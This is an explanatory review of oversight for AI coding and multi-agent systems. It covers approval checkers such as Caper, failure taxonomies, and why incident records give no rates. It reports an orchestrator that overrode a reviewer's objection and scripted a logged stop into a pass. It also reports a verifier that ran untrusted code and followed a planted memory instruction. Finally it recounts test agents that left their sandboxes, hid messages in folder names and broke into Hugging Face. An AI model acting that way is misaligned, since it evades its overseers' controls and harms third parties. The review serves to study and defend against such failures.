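Caper's developers tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark where an ordinary coding request can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also secretly deletes or overwrites another file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

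| Approval | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest to compare, because both come from Claude Code with the same agent and the same checker model. The checker was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode figures don't measure the classifier Anthropic normally uses.

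The hidden-damage tasks suit Caper particularly well because its report shows deleted files. Still, another comparison supports its use of observed effects. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the checker blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because the predictions left it uncertain. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them.

Showing a checker the observed effects of actions does not make up for poor judgement. When a weaker model served as the checker, this information cut false blocks from 54% to 5%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. When the information arrives also matters. A rival system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the hidden-damage tasks still ended in harm.

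Caper adds little time or expense. The trial run adds about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The checker takes about three seconds to decide, with or without the report, and the cost per SABER task rises from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The loss of completed work is larger. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval. Caper blocked almost a quarter of all commands there, but SABER has no safe twins, so it can't be used to measure how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

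Caper checks only shell commands, so it would miss direct file edits like those in Ji and colleagues' test. It also can't undo effects outside the saved environment. If a worker in the payments pipeline used a shell command to send the $14,000 transfer, the trial run would have to block the connection to the bank. Caper's report would show an attempted payment, and the checker would still need to find out whether finance had approved it.

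## Records of multi-agent runs and real incidents

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks researchers designed, so they knew the right answer in advance. Logs of complete runs and reports on real incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But someone has to work out afterwards what went wrong, often from a record one of the agents wrote.

### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) carried out the first large study of this kind, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They analysed 150 traces (complete records of runs) and sorted the failures into 14 types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Human annotators who labelled the same traces agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A language model then labelled a larger dataset, *MAD*, of 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks,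 marking whether each type of failure occurred in each trace.

The table gives each type's share of all the failures found.

| Category | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
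| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
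| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

Missing, incomplete and incorrect verification together account for 17.3% of the failures. These runs mostly involved programming, mathematics and similar work, so the figure measures failures in checking whether a task was done properly, not the share of unsafe actions that a checker misses.

Withheld information accounts for less than 1%, but this figure may undercount the facts lost in handoffs, because an annotator has to notice that something is absent from a message to apply the label. If a summary says finance approved a payment but drops the word "unverified", as in Hu's experiments, an annotator might not apply the label, because the agent did pass on the claim.

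### Debates that ended with the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens after the first mistake. In the tests, several models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built a taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

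They found a failure to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, for example when agents received a correction and ignored it. A high figure is unsurprising, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. The effects of changing the design are more informative. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

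A checker that joins a discussion as one more participant could have the same problem as a correct minority, because the group can outvote its objections. In Wang's tests, a warning similarly didn't stop the software, which logged it and continued.

The taxonomy comes only from failed debates, so it can't show which errors cause a debate to fail. Pitre and colleagues therefore also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and 91.2% contained at least one error too.

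| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appeared in a third of the failed debates and were just as common in the successful ones. Someone who read only the failed debates would miss this and might try to fix those errors first.

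### Why failure records cannot give rates

The same problem affects any collection of failures, including incident reports. Suppose the payments company made 10,000 transfers, 50 of them unsafe, and an investigation finds that 40 of the 50 never went to the checker. Whether skipping the checker is dangerous depends on how often safe transfers skip it too:

P(unsafe | skipped) = P(skipped | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(skipped)

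The investigation's file on the 50 unsafe transfers would be the same whether 80% or 8% of all transfers skip the checker, but the risk for a skipped transfer would differ. If 80% skip it, the risk is 40 in 8,000, or 0.5%, the same as for any other transfer. If 8% skip it, the risk is 40 in 800, or 5%.

Failure records also leave out the checker's successes. If it had stopped another 950 unsafe transfers, a file of money lost would include none of them and would show only the checker's misses. Failure records also omit failures that nobody noticed.

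### Logs from seven projects

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, avoided part of this problem by examining everything they had done with one workflow over about seven weeks. The record covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself. Claude Code did the work under several controls:

- The user approves each stage, from the first decision to the list of tasks, before the next begins.
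- A reviewer agent with read-only tools compares each document with a fixed list of defects.
- A worker agent, called the executor, receives one task and a list of the files it may change.
- After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the files with an inventory taken at the start. If it finds a change that no task declared, it should stop.

Apart from the reviewer's read-only tools, almost all of these controls are instructions to a model. No software forces the orchestrator to obey them.

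Abdo and Brom used scripts to extract most of the counts from the logs, and read the flagged checks in full. They had designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code had written the logs and also carried out the analysis. Separate agent sessions then reviewed the draft and found claims that the data didn't support, and the researchers corrected them.

The surviving records show 132 calls to the reviewer, with reports for 111 of them. Two projects have no reviewer data, so the true number of calls is probably higher. On first review, the reviewer found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents. Only 5 of its 111 reports listed no problems. Nobody checked how many of these defects were real.

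The orchestrator often called the reviewer when the workflow didn't require it. In three projects, 51 calls were repeat reviews that the instructions hadn't asked for. Of these, 30 followed a report with no blocking defects, and 29 of the 30 came from a single project, the revision of a technical book. Six of the 30 still found blocking defects in the revised document.

In the same project, however, the orchestrator skipped an important review. It had asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and got a vague answer about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." It treated this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to workers without getting another review or asking the user. The researchers later ordered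 it to undo the replacement.

In this case, the reviewer received the tasks and found the problem, so coverage and detection worked, but enforcement failed. The reviewer had rated the problem "serious", one level below "blocking", so the orchestrator should have passed it to the user to decide.

The file checks had a similar weakness. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in four of those. A program that synchronised files with cloud storage caused the changes in six of the 11. In another of the 11, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but work continued.

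At least three times, the orchestrator also updated the baseline inventory to match changes made outside any task. In one case, it created a file at the researchers' request and then added it to the inventory. In another, the synchronisation program had moved a whole folder to the trash, and the orchestrator restored the files and took a new inventory. These changes seem to have been harmless, but later checks compare the files only with the new inventory, so they would also miss a harmful change recorded in the same way.

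The 11 flagged checks don't give the rate of undeclared changes, because Abdo and Brom found more of them in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. They didn't count these because some depended on judgement. Nobody can recompute the individual checks, because the orchestrator, which kept the records of work it directed, saved inventories only for whole rounds.

The executors mostly kept to their declared files and left only one undeclared change in the project folders, which the check caught. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the controls caused the executors to behave this way. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, but they haven't tested this.

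### A verifier that ran untrusted code

A checker with the power to act can also cause harm. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) recorded 27,826 runs in which an orchestrator worked with four subagents. In every task, the researchers gave one subagent a risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or following an attacker's instructions.

In one run, the user wanted explanatory comments added to an old program from an untrusted file. The first subagent wrote the new version and checked it with a parser, which reads code without running it. The orchestrator then assigned a second subagent to verify the result. It repeated the safe checks but also ran the untrusted program. The subagent reported that everything was fine. The orchestrator accepted the report and treated the test run as stronger evidence than the parser's result.

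The program happened to be harmless, but if it had contained malicious code, the verification step would have run it. The orchestrator judged the check by how thorough it looked, without assessing whether running the program was safe or necessary.

In another run, the verifier caused damage. The user had asked for one file to be made read-only, and the first subagent did this correctly. The verifier then followed an instruction hidden in the agents' memory and gave every user of the computer permission to change a configuration file. It reported no problems, and the orchestrator never looked at the configuration file.

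Read-only access, which Nguyen and Tran gave their verifier, would have prevented the second failure. A developer could prevent the first by blocking the verifier from running code or by confining it to a disposable sandbox.

The wider results show how much the timing of a check matters. When all four subagents had answered and at least one response contradicted another, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks where the orchestrator corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% where it did so afterwards. An independent check came before the action in 46.8% of tasks with OpenCode and 19.0% with OpenClaw, two of the three agent programs tested.

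However, an early check didn't guarantee a better outcome. With one model in OpenCode, requiring verification before action increased the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, but the final harm score barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.3 out of 100. Every team in these tasks included a risky subagent, so the figures don't show how often verifiers cause harm in ordinary use.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

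In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal server.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found they could leave messages on Artifactory. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

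The attack began as an attempt to fool a checker. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the code that proves a task is solved. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their transcripts for whether they had obtained the code legitimately. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the generated code would have been enough to pass.

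To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the safety classifiers, system prompts and Auto-review that it uses in its products. It did monitor models' written reasoning, but had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. The remaining checks were network restrictions, a cybersecurity monitoring tool and the staff who responded to its alerts. OpenAI's report mentions no checker agent that reviewed individual actions in these runs.

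**What they picked up.** The table lists the main warnings in OpenAI's account.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None recorded |
| June 27 | The monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
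| July 5 | An alert followed a failure of Artifactory | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 9 | Network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet | None recorded; the agent got out through Artifactory |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving access rights | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

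The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The tool had detected suspicious activity and staff had correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. What the staff knew also seems not to have reached the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, these leaders didn't realise that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered.

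The repairs on those two days removed a shared password and blocked the weakness the agents had used. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names, and had reached the internet again.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's account lists no alert to its staff during those days. On July 16, Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

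The July 19 alert, which came at 12:03 UTC, concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took full control of a machine. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the earlier break-in and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21.

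**Gaps in OpenAI's report.** OpenAI's report leaves out which team observed the message board in May, whom that team told, the reasons for the decision on June 27, whether the refused connection on July 9 raised an alarm, and when someone first looked at the July 19 alert. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this point.

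The outside investigation doesn't fill these gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. METR says the agreed period was June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from July 7 or later. METR studied how the agents behaved, and its scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation. The account of the alerts and responses therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

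The transcripts may not be completely reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but a checker that reads only an agent's transcript would need protection against disguised commands.

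### Monitoring inside OpenAI

METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring had at first left out reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. OpenAI says it eventually wants to monitor every run in which a model has access to tools.

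OpenAI has also changed what should happen after a warning. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also tested Auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Both results suggest that better coverage would have helped, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the agents had done, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either system.

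Paging someone earlier might not have prevented the attack, because the June 27 alert came much earlier and didn't stop the test. The new procedure still depends on people to interpret the alert correctly and pause the run. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still building software to end a test automatically if nobody responds.
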